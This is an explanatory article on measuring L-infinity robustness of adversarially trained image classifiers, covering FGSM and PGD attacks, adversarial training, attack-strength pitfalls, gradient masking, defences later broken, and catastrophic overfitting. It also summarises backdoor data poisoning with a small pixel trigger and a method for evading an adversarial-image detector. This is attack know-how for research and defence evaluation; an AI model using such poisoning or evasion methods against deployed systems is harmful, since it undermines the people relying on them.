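# L-infinity robustness of adversarially trained image classifiers: how it is measured and how it relates to backdoor triggers

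## What is L-infinity robustness, and how does adversarial training pursue it?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Almost all current classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through a long chain of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic uses millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure tunes until the network's answers agree with the labels of a large set of example images. Such a network may classify more than 90% of new pictures of the same kind correctly. Yet someone who knows the weights can usually make the network mislabel a picture it had classified correctly by changing the pixels by amounts too small to notice. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. Adversarial training, the best-studied countermeasure, generates adversarial examples during training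 and teaches the network to label them correctly. Measuring how well this works requires first specifying which alterations are allowed.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For a given image, they searched for the smallest change that would make a network return a class they chose, while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. They found one for every sample they tried, both handwritten digits and photographs. The direction of a change evidently matters far more than its size, because random noise reduced accuracy much less. On the digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. With random noise of standard deviation 1, about half of the answers were still correct, even though the digits were hardly readable.

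### The L-infinity ball and robust accuracy

Szegedy and colleagues measured size by the L2 norm, the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes. Most later work on images uses the L-infinity norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. Write the image x as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour channel at each position, and the change δ as a list of the same length. Then

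‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ|

and the L-infinity ball of radius ε around x contains every image x + δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. Geometrically this "ball" is a box. Each pixel value may move up or down by ε whatever the others do, so an attacker who has shifted one value by the full amount can shift all the rest as well at no extra charge. Turning a single black pixel white, on the other hand, is out of bounds.

An image file cannot hold values below 0 or above 1, so Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, include this valid range in the threat model, the set of changes the attacker may make. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) describes the two clipping operations this takes in practice, first clipping each value to the interval from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε and then to the valid range.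 With ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, a pixel value of 0.02 can become anything from 0 to 0.051.

Robust accuracy measures worst-case performance over this box. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the fraction of images that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation in the allowed set. If the classifier mislabels any point in an image's box, the image counts as a failure, however rare such points are. Because the box includes the unaltered image, robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the model labels correctly.

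Researchers cannot check robustness by testing every permitted version of an image. At ε = 8/255, a pixel value stored in 8 bits has up to 17 permitted levels, so a small colour image with 3,072 values has up to 17³⁰⁷² permitted versions, a number with almost 3,800 digits. Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Researchers therefore run an attack, a search procedure that looks for a misclassified point in the box. If the search finds one, the image is not robust, but if it fails, the image may be robust or the search may have been poor. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes the result of an attack as an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Researchers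 usually assume a white-box attacker, who knows the model completely.

### Where the usual bounds come from

Three datasets carry most of the research, each with its customary ε.

| Dataset | Contents | Usual ε |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits in grey, 28 × 28 pixels (784 values), 60,000 training images | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Colour photographs in ten classes, 32 × 32 pixels (3,072 values) | 8/255 ≈ 0.031 |
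| ImageNet | Larger photographs in 1,000 classes, 1.28 million for training and 50,000 for validation | 4/255 ≈ 0.016 |

The first argument for bounding the change to each pixel value separately was based on the precision of digital images. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out that an image with 8 bits per pixel discards everything finer than 1/255 of its range, so a sensible classifier should not change its answer over differences that small. None of the bounds in the table is that small, so they need a different justification.

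MNIST images are nearly binary, with each pixel showing either ink or no ink. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that a classifier should therefore tolerate changes within a range of width 0.5, since people can still read the digits easily, and they used ε = 0.25. The value 0.3 comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which trained and tested its digit classifier at that size. The same paper points out that an attacker who can change every pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniform grey, so no classifier can be robust to changes of that size.

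The CIFAR-10 convention also comes from Mądry and colleagues, who allowed each pixel value to change by up to 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. Older CIFAR-10 figures are hard to compare with theirs. For example, Goodfellow and colleagues reported attacks at ε = 0.1, but on preprocessed images whose values had a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so their ε is in different units.

The bounds used on ImageNet shrank over time. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) limited most of its experiments to ε ≤ 16 on the 0–255 scale, because people perceive such changes as slight noise, if at all. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) used bounds of 2 and 4 on the same scale, and reports that robust models are difficult to train when ε is large. Even at ε = 2, an attack reduced an ordinary ImageNet network's accuracy to about 0.05%, compared with 43% for the paper's adversarially trained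 network. *Fast is better than free* (2020) used the same bounds, written as 2/255 and 4/255, and *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) describes 4/255 as common practice.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, then fixed the bound at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The values came from the literature, and RobustBench gave a perceptual reason for them, that the true label should stay the same everywhere in the box. That is surely true at 4/255, but it would also be true at larger bounds, and the history suggests that the ImageNet value owes as much to what training could achieve as to what people can see. Both bounds have remained standard. When Bunzel (2026) surveyed the leaderboard in *VanillaBench*, it held 98 robust models for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 38 for CIFAR-100 (a version with a hundred classes) at the same bound, and 30 for ImageNet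 at 4/255.

### Why small changes add up

How can a change of 3% per pixel value overturn a classification? Goodfellow and colleagues answered with the simplest possible classifier, a linear one. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products to give a score, w·x. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. Under the L-infinity bound the attacker gets the largest increase by moving every pixel value by the full ε in the direction of the sign of its weight, δ = ε · sign(w), and the score then rises by

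w·δ = ε · Σᵢ |wᵢ| = ε ‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁, the L1 norm of the weights, is the sum of their absolute values.

Suppose a linear classifier takes images with 3,072 values, and each of its weights is either 0.01 or −0.01. The L1 norm of the weights is 30.72, so an attacker with ε = 8/255 can shift the score by up to 8/255 × 30.72, or about 0.96. If the score is the log-odds of "cat", the classifier gives an image with a score of 0.9 a 71% probability of being a cat, and the attacker can lower that to just below 50%.

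Suppose the attacker still moves every value by 8/255 but chooses the signs by coin toss. Each pixel value contributes as much as before, but about half of the contributions are positive and half negative, so they mostly cancel. The typical shift (its standard deviation) is ε × 0.01 × √3072, or about 0.017, which is 55 times smaller than with chosen signs. That factor is the square root of the number of inputs, so the advantage of a chosen direction over a random one grows with the size of the image. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size on ImageNet, it would be about 388. This is why heavy random noise did so little damage to the digit classifiers of Szegedy and colleagues, and why testing a model on noisy images reveals almost nothing about its worst case.

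Goodfellow and colleagues went further and proposed that deep networks are vulnerable because they, too, behave almost linearly. Later evidence has weakened this claim. Many networks are piecewise linear, so the boundaries between their linear pieces can be computed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) did this along the line from an image to its adversarial counterpart. If the linear explanation were right, both images would lie on the same piece. They lay on different pieces, and the network was markedly less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random direction. The linear example still shows how thousands of tiny changes can add up to a large one, but it does not fully explain why networks fail.

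### Two attacks: FGSM and PGD

For a deep network there is no single list of weights whose signs the attacker can copy. There is a substitute, the gradient of the loss. The loss L(θ, x, y) is the quantity that training pushes down, a measure of how badly a network with weights θ does on image x with correct label y. Its gradient with respect to the image, ∇ₓL, says for each pixel value whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and one backward pass through the network computes it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues treats the loss as if it were linear in the image and takes a single step of full size:

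x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

For a two-class linear model, FGSM finds the worst perturbation in the box exactly. At ε = 0.25, it raised the error rate of such a model, trained to tell threes from sevens in MNIST, from 1.6% to 99%. For a deep network, FGSM only approximates the worst perturbation, but it often still does a lot of damage. At the same ε, a maxout network, which is a stronger model, misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM images.

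A network's loss surface bends, and the gradient at the original image may be a poor guide to the far corner of the box. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes shorter steps and computes the gradient anew after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which for the L-infinity ball is the clipping described above. The search usually starts at a random point in the box. Each step aims to increase the loss; "descent" in the name refers to the loss with its sign reversed. Using the sign of the gradient suits the L-infinity norm because every pixel value moves by the full α, however small its share of the gradient. In the CIFAR-10 training of Mądry and colleagues, ε was 8, α was 2 and the attack took 7 steps. Four steps in the same direction move a pixel value from its original level to the edge of the box, which leaves three steps for changing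 direction. A targeted version of PGD lowers the loss for a class the attacker chooses, so that the model assigns the image to that class rather than just any wrong one.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Szegedy and colleagues, who first described adversarial examples, also trained on them. They mixed a pool of adversarial examples into the MNIST training data and continually replaced part of the pool. This brought a small network's error on ordinary test digits below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% with a standard penalty on large weights. Their search procedure was slow, but FGSM was fast enough to produce new examples against the current weights at every step. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to train a maxout network on an equal mix of the ordinary loss and the loss on FGSM images, which cut the network's error rate on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained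 the same kind of network with random noise of ±ε on each pixel. Its error rate on FGSM images was still 86.2%, roughly what the linear example would lead us to expect.

Mądry and colleagues gave the method the form that it still has. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. They asked for weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

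The attacker tries to maximize the loss (the inner problem), and the trainer tries to minimize that maximum (the outer problem). E is the average over images and their labels. If the worst-case loss were close to zero, no allowed perturbation could fool the network, including those found by attacks not yet invented. Earlier defences targeted particular attacks and gave no such guarantee. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so adversarial training uses PGD to approximate the maximum.

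One step of training on CIFAR-10 then runs as follows.

1. Draw a small batch of training images with their labels, and hold the weights fixed.
2. For each image, start from a random point in its box and take seven PGD steps, clipping after each one.
3. Put the perturbed images in place of the originals and keep the correct labels.
4. Compute the loss on the perturbed images and its gradient with respect to the weights, and move the weights a little so as to lower it.

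Training changes the weights slightly after each batch, so the attack generates new adversarial examples against the updated weights for the next batch. This prevents the network from memorising a fixed set of adversarial examples.

Step 4 treats the perturbation as a constant, although the worst perturbation changes whenever the weights do, so it is not obvious that this works. Danskin's theorem says that, for a smooth loss, the gradient at the true inner maximum gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neither condition quite holds here, because the networks have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues therefore relied on experiments. The loss on adversarial images fell steadily during training. When they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around a single image, and repeated this for several images, the searches ended at many different points with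 very similar losses and no outliers. They took this as evidence that PGD comes close to the best that any gradient-based attack can do, but granted that such attacks might miss isolated points with much higher loss.

Adversarial training can fail to produce robustness if the inner attack is weak. In the same experiments, networks trained on FGSM images at a large ε learned to handle only those images and showed no robustness to PGD. At smaller ε, the loss is often linear enough within the box for a one-step attack to suffice, and *Fast is better than free* later used one to train ImageNet models at 2/255 and 4/255 in 12 hours. Network capacity also matters. Small networks trained with PGD sometimes predicted the same class for every image, though they could learn the task well enough from unaltered images.

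A faster inner attack is attractive because each PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), which first brought PGD training to ImageNet, used 53 machines and estimates the total training time as the ordinary training time multiplied by the number of attack steps. The search for perturbations still accounts for all the extra computation, according to *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026), which proposes a way to avoid it. Despite the extra computation, *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) ranks adversarial training as the most effective defence against adversarial examples.

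### The attack in training and the attack in evaluation

PGD is used in both training and evaluation. In training, it generates the examples the network learns from. It runs on every image in every pass through the data, so it has to be fast, and if it misses the worst point in the box, the network only learns a little less. In evaluation, PGD is used to measure robustness, so if it fails to find an adversarial example that exists, the image is wrongly counted as robust.

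The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues shows how much measured robust accuracy depends on the attack. It was trained against seven-step PGD at ε = 8/255 and classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. The weights and the bound were the same in each test, so the true robust accuracy was at most 45.8%, and testing with FGSM alone would have overstated it by at least ten points. A robust accuracy is therefore close to meaningless without the name and settings of the attack, and most published figures now come from AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein assembled for evaluation.

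### Backdoor attacks

An adversarial example alters only the test image, whereas a backdoor attack also alters the training data. The attacker adds a pattern, called the trigger, to some of the training images so that the model learns to associate it with a target class. Anyone who then adds the trigger to a test image can make the model predict that class. The taxonomy of attacks by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test data. The poisoning rate, which is the share of training images that the attacker alters, can be very low. In a CIFAR-10 experiment in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the trigger was a checkerboard of 3 × 3 pixels and the poisoning rate was 0.5%. Ordinary training on these data produced a model with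 a clean accuracy of 94.8%, high enough to arouse no suspicion, and an attack success rate of 100%. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images, from classes other than the target, that the model assigns to the target class. The experiment used clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels correct, so a person who checks the labels finds nothing wrong. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger to images of any class and relabels them as the target.

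## How strong must an attack be to measure robustness?

A classifier that withstands one attack on an image may still fail under a stronger one, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that one working attack is enough to refute a claim of robustness, whereas proving the claim requires showing that no attack can work.

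Several attacks together can give a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy than any one of them. Suppose a model classifies 850 of 1,000 test images correctly and an attack breaks 330 of them, so its robust accuracy is at most 52%. A second attack breaks only 300, which on its own would give a bound of 55%. But if 40 of those 300 images withstood the first attack, the two attacks together lower the bound to 48%. Athalye and colleagues recommend scoring this way, counting an image as robust only if it withstands every attack tried. Adding an attack then never raises the measured robust accuracy. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof of robustness, however many attacks fail.

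### A larger bound or a better search

People call an attack "strong" if it has a larger ε or if it searches the same box more thoroughly. Increasing ε tests robustness to larger perturbations, while searching more thoroughly gives a more accurate estimate of robustness at the same ε. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) give figures for both in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*. They trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, on CIFAR-10 with their own variant of adversarial training. Its clean accuracy is 80.24%, and its robust accuracy is as follows.

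| Attack | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| One FGSM step from a random start | 65.00% | 51.13% |
| GAMA-PGD, 100 steps | 51.40% | 22.73% |
| AutoAttack | 50.88% | 22.05% |

GAMA-PGD, a version of PGD with a more elaborate loss, leaves 51.40% accuracy at 8/255. The single FGSM step leaves almost the same accuracy at 16/255, but the two figures mean different things. The GAMA-PGD figure is within about half a percentage point of the lowest accuracy that any attack in the study reached at 8/255. The FGSM figure greatly overstates robustness at 16/255, where AutoAttack leaves less than half as much accuracy.

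### Steps, step size and restarts

At a fixed ε, the strength of PGD depends on its settings. Addepalli and colleagues attacked the same ResNet-18 in nine ways at ε = 8/255, and the table lists eight of them. The third column is steps times restarts, which is the number of gradient steps the attack takes on an image when every run fails.

| Attack | Steps × restarts | Total steps | Robust accuracy |
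|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1,000 × 1 | 1,000 | 56.15% |
| PGD | 50 × 1,000 | 50,000 | 55.37% |
| MD attack | 100 × 1 | 100 | 51.47% |
| GAMA-PGD | 100 × 1 | 100 | 51.40% |
| MD attack, multi-targeted | 100 × 10 | 1,000 | 51.19% |
| ODS | 100 × 100 | 10,000 | 50.94% |
| GAMA, multi-targeted | 100 × 5 | 500 | 50.90% |
| AutoAttack | 100 × 20 | about 2,000, plus 5,000 queries | 50.88% |

More steps give the search time to change direction. Going from seven steps to 20 lowered the measured accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network by about four points. Further steps lower accuracy less. Doldo and colleagues ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps on 12 models from RobustBench. On each model, half of the images that PGD broke were broken within two or three steps, although a few images can take thousands. Nearly all the computation in a long run therefore goes to images that PGD never breaks. Running 1,000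 steps on each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images takes 50 million forward and backward passes, as many as going through the training set 39 times.

Much of this effort is wasted. When PGD uses a fixed step size and no memory of earlier steps, each point depends only on the one before it, so a search that returns to an earlier point will repeat the same loop until it is stopped. Doldo and colleagues found in 2025 that this happens often. In a typical case, the loss rises towards a point just outside the box. One step carries the search along the wall of the box past the best position, the next carries it back, and the search alternates between these two points until the steps run out. Their version of PGD stores a short hash of every perturbation and stops when one recurs or when the model misclassifies the image. It gives the same result as the full run. It saved 42% to 96% of the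 steps for 10 of the 12 models and less than 2% for the other two.

The step size determines how finely an attack can search. In *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022) report that early work used a fixed step such as ε/4, but the best fixed value differs from model to model. Newer attacks start with steps as large as 2ε to explore the box, then gradually shrink them. When they switched their own attack from a fixed ε/4 to such a shrinking schedule, the measured accuracy of 15 CIFAR-10 models fell by only 0.02 to 0.40 points.

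Doldo and colleagues report that PGD with a fixed step size often matches or beats Auto-PGD, which adapts its step size. This result needs caution because their Auto-PGD attack was probably set up incorrectly. It left one widely used CIFAR-10 model with 69.35% accuracy, while Auto-PGD in a test by Antoniou and colleagues left the same model with 61.74%, using a fifth of the steps. Both figures are upper bounds on the model's robust accuracy, so the lower one is the tighter bound.

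Restarts repeat the search from new random points in the box. They also help little against adversarially trained models. In the table above, 50,000 steps spread over 1,000 restarts leave 55.37% accuracy, less than a point below a single long run. Antoniou and colleagues found that using five restarts instead of one improved the attack by only 0.04 to 0.19 points. They cite as a likely reason that random points in the box often produce nearly the same model output, so the runs end alike. The ODS attack in the table counters this by using its first two steps to push the outputs apart. Restarts matter more for models with erratic outputs. Repeating an attack on such models can often cut accuracy by 10% or more, according to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*.

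### Why the loss matters more than the number of steps

The largest gap in the table is between plain PGD and the other attacks. GAMA-PGD with 100 steps reduces accuracy to 51.40%, almost five points lower than PGD with 1,000 steps. The two attacks differ mainly in their loss functions.

Plain PGD uses the cross-entropy, the same loss as in training. If the model gives the correct class y the probability pᵧ, the cross-entropy is −log pᵧ. The main alternative is the margin loss. Write zⱼ for the raw score that the model gives to class j before it turns the scores into probabilities. The margin loss is the best wrong score minus the correct one:

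margin = max over j ≠ y of zⱼ − zᵧ

The margin, which is the largest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit, is above zero exactly when the model is wrong. Cross-entropy has no such threshold when there are more than two classes. For example, one perturbation of a cat image might lower the probability of "cat" to 0.30 and spread the rest over three other classes, at 0.28, 0.22 and 0.20. The model is still correct, and the cross-entropy is 1.20. Another might leave "cat" at 0.45 but raise "dog" to 0.46. The model is now wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.80. An attack that maximises cross-entropy will therefore end up with the first perturbation, even though only the second causes an error. The margin ranks them correctly, at −0.07 for the first and +0.02 for the second.

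Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, even a perfect search may end at a point that the model classifies correctly, and more steps only bring the attack closer to that point. Cross-entropy can also fail because its gradient rounds to zero when the model puts practically all its probability on the correct class, which leaves the attack no direction to follow.

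GAMA-PGD uses a different loss from plain PGD and also shrinks its steps. Antoniou and colleagues isolated the effect of the loss by changing only that in attacks on 25 adversarially trained models. Each attack took 100 steps of fixed size, starting from the unaltered image. One of the models was a ResNet-18 by Addepalli and others with the same clean accuracy of 80.24%. Its accuracy under attack was 56.00% with cross-entropy and 51.88% with the margin loss, so the loss alone accounts for about four points. On another CIFAR-10 model, switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss lowered accuracy by more than six points, from 66.67% to 60.40%.

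No single loss worked best on all 25 models: the margin loss gave the lower robustness estimate on 22, cross-entropy did on two, and they tied on one. Nobody can tell in advance which loss will work better on a given model, so Antoniou and colleagues divided the 100 steps into stages with different losses, starting with cross-entropy and then switching to the margin loss or a rescaled version of it called the DLR loss. These combinations beat each loss used alone on all 25 models without extra computation. An evaluator with limited compute should therefore try another loss before adding steps.

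The choice of target class also affects measured robustness. An untargeted attack usually pursues whichever wrong class currently scores highest, which may not be the easiest to reach. A multi-targeted attack tries the wrong classes one after another. In the ResNet-18 table, this lowers robust accuracy from 51.40% to 50.90% under GAMA and from 51.47% to 51.19% under MD, using five and ten times as many steps respectively. Aiming at one randomly chosen class makes the attack harder. Athalye and colleagues do this deliberately on ImageNet, where confusing a German shepherd with a Doberman means little. Such a test gives a convincing success rate for an attack, but it overstates a defence's robust accuracy.

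### Gradient masking

All these settings rely on the gradient to lead the attack toward adversarial examples. Suppose someone rounds an undefended classifier's final scores to very fine steps. Its predictions hardly change, but the gradient is now zero almost everywhere, so PGD never leaves its starting point and the measured robust accuracy is about as high as the clean accuracy. The adversarial examples all still exist, and Tramèr and colleagues, who use this example, note that an attacker can easily find them by removing the rounding or by estimating the gradient from the outputs at nearby points. Researchers call it gradient masking when a model has adversarial examples but its gradients are useless for finding them.

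Athalye and colleagues found three ways in which the design of a defence can cause it, and a countermeasure for each.

- Some defences contain an operation with no gradient or a wrong one, such as rounding or JPEG compression. The attacker runs the model as it is to get the output, but substitutes a smooth approximation of the operation when computing the gradient.
- Randomised defences, which for instance resize the image by a random amount, give a different gradient each time. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
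- Defences that first process the image through a long loop of computation can make the gradient vanish or explode. The attacker rewrites the problem in other variables, in which the loop drops out, or again uses an approximation.

They also list five warning signs. Each describes something that cannot happen if the gradient attack is working properly.

1. A one-step attack breaks more images than an iterative attack.
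2. An attack that cannot see the model's gradients breaks more images than one that can.
3. With no limit on the perturbation, the attack still fails on some images.
4. Random sampling, with 100,000 points or more per image, finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
5. A larger ε does not increase the attack's success.

The third sign is a success rate below 100% when the attacker may change the image without limit. Such an attacker can replace the image with a picture of something else, so any failure must be due to a flaw in the attack.

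Many later papers concluded that a defence did not mask its gradients if it showed none of the signs on the list. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that the signs do not cover every case, so they cannot serve as a conclusive test. They are mainly concerned with defences that inject random noise into the network. Usable gradients are also not enough to guarantee a good measurement, though they are necessary for one, as the ResNet-18 of Addepalli and colleagues shows. The model passes the usual checks, since its accuracy falls to zero under seven-step PGD as ε grows, and attacks without gradients do worse than attacks with them. Yet PGD with 1,000 steps still overstated its robust accuracy by more than five points because the loss was poorly chosen.

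### Published defences that later attacks overturned

Errors in measured robustness can be large. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 that claimed robustness, without a proof, against an attacker who knows the model completely. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, each within the threat model of the original paper. Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues defeated all 13 defences they examined from three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The table gives some of the L-infinity results from both studies, at a bound of 8/255 or 0.031.

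| Defence | Dataset | Claimed robust accuracy | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| k-winners-take-all | CIFAR-10 | 13.1% | 0% |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 50.0% | 0.16% |

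Thermometer encoding replaces every pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its inventors wanted to break the near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. Because the encoding changes in jumps, it has no gradient, so the inventors had to devise their own attack to test the defence. With adversarial training added, the model kept 80% accuracy under that attack. Their paper also reported that adversarial images made on a different model reduced accuracy to 67%. This was a warning sign, because an attacker who cannot see the model should do worse than one who can. Athalye and colleagues later replaced each jump with a smooth ramp, only when computing the gradient, and accuracy fell to 30%.

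Plain adversarial training did better. The network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy under the attacks of Athalye and colleagues, in line with its published claims. Only one other defence among the nine held up. It was also a form of adversarial training, and it kept about 15% at the smaller bound of 0.015. Adding the encoding had thus made adversarial training worse. The encoding badly weakened the attack used in the inner problem of adversarial training, so the network was never trained on the perturbations that a good attack finds.

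By 2020, authors had learned to test a defence with an adaptive attack, one designed for that particular defence. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of papers doing so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Almost all of the 13 defences they defeated had been tested this way, which makes their result more troubling than that of 2018. They used well-known techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers.

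The k-winners-take-all defence is designed to mask gradients. Each layer keeps only its largest outputs and sets the others to zero. Changing the image by less than 0.1% can change which outputs are kept, so the loss consists of small plateaus with sudden jumps between them, and the gradient at a point describes only its own plateau. The original evaluation used 20 to 40 attack steps, as well as adversarial images generated on a separately trained copy of the network. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the current image, and needed only 100 of these steps. They add that adversarial images generated on another network typically succeed less than half the time, so testing with them can hardly refute a claim of 50% robust accuracy.

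Another of the 13 defences tried to detect adversarial images instead of classifying them correctly. It added noise to the input and rejected the image if the scores shifted more than they do for ordinary images. Its paper reported a detection rate of 71.4%. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that PGD produces images on which the model is unusually confident, while attacks that search for the smallest possible change produce images that are unusually sensitive to noise. The detector relied on these traits, so Tramèr and colleagues avoided them by pushing the scores of the altered image towards those of an ordinary image from another class. This cut the detection rate to 17%. Accounting for the added noise as well cut it to zero, below the detector's false-alarm rate on unaltered images, and the altered images still fooled the classifier every time.

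No single attack would have defeated all 13 defences, so Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. They recommend starting with a simple attack on the whole defence, identifying the one or two components the defence depends on most, choosing a consistent loss, and trying gradient-free attacks when gradients fail. Athalye and colleagues ask defenders to state a precise threat model, make a testable claim accompanied by code and the trained model, and carry out an adaptive attack once the defence is final. The threat model should not limit the attacker's computing time, because slowing an attack down does not make a defence more robust. If the defender changes the defence after the adaptive attack, that attack has to start again.

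Carlini and others collected similar advice in a 2019 guide, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. Doldo and colleagues cite it for the common recommendation to run at least 1,000 attack steps. Tramèr and colleagues cite it when they criticise a paper for not plotting accuracy against ε. The plot takes little compute, and a curve that flattens out above zero suggests masked gradients. The ResNet-18 results suggest that running 1,000 steps is a precaution that helps little if the attack uses the wrong loss.

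### Catastrophic overfitting

A weak attack can do more damage in training than in evaluation. A network trained on FGSM images often becomes more robust to both FGSM and PGD at first. Then its accuracy under PGD can suddenly collapse, sometimes to zero, while its accuracy under FGSM stays high. In this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, the network has learned to make the one-step attack fail but still has adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues had already seen networks that resisted only FGSM. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025) show in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* how abruptly the failure sets in as ε grows. They trained large CIFAR-10 networks with FGSM and with N-FGSM, a variant that adds strong random noise before the step, and tested each network at the ε used in its training.

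| ε | FGSM: clean | FGSM: AutoAttack | N-FGSM: clean | N-FGSM: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 90.81% | 74.72% | 89.27% | 73.14% |
| 4/255 | 87.86% | 61.58% | 86.34% | 59.81% |
| 8/255 | 84.89% | 0.00% | 74.73% | 41.65% |
| 12/255 | 80.23% | 0.00% | 62.56% | 30.17% |
| 16/255 | 74.61% | 0.00% | 52.89% | 22.50% |

At 4/255, FGSM training works slightly better than the noisy variant, but at 8/255 it produces a network with no robustness. This collapsed network's clean accuracy is ten points higher than the noisy variant's. Someone who checked only clean and FGSM accuracy would think it was an excellent model.

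The same happens on ImageNet. Mehouachi and Jabari cite results by De Jorge and others for a ResNet-50 trained with FGSM, which kept 25.86% accuracy under 50-step PGD at 4/255 but only 0.08% at 6/255. The collapse also depends partly on chance. In Mehouachi and Jabari's own CIFAR-10 experiment, three runs differed only in their random seed. Two trained normally, but in the third, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 47% to 16% at the 37th pass through the data. A short PGD test on held-out images during training is therefore enough to notice the collapse, and the trainer can then go back to an earlier version of the network.

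Why it happens is less clear. Mehouachi and Jabari point to the shape of the gradient. Because FGSM moves every pixel value by the full ε, its step can point well away from the gradient. If the gradient g has d entries, the angle θ between g and the FGSM step satisfies

cos θ = ‖g‖₁ / (√d · ‖g‖₂)

If all 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-10 gradient have the same size, the cosine between the step and the gradient is 1, so the step follows the gradient exactly. If only 30 entries matter, all equally large, the cosine is about 0.1 and the angle 84 degrees, so nearly the whole step goes into pixels that have no influence on the loss. In their experiments, the gradient became sharply more concentrated just as the collapse began, but this is a correlation, and the concentration could be a symptom of the collapse. Their remedy, which adjusts the shape of the step to the concentration of each gradient, prevented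 the collapse in their tests, but so did N-FGSM, which does not measure concentration.

One-step training can make a model almost as robust as multi-step training does, provided something prevents the collapse. Mehouachi and Jabari compared methods on a ResNet-18 at 8/255 under the same protocol. PGD training reached 50.49% accuracy under AutoAttack and took 3.5 times as long as FGSM training. Their own one-step method, combined with random noise and a term that keeps the model's outputs on the noisy and attacked images similar, reached 49.62% and took 1.4 times as long as FGSM training.

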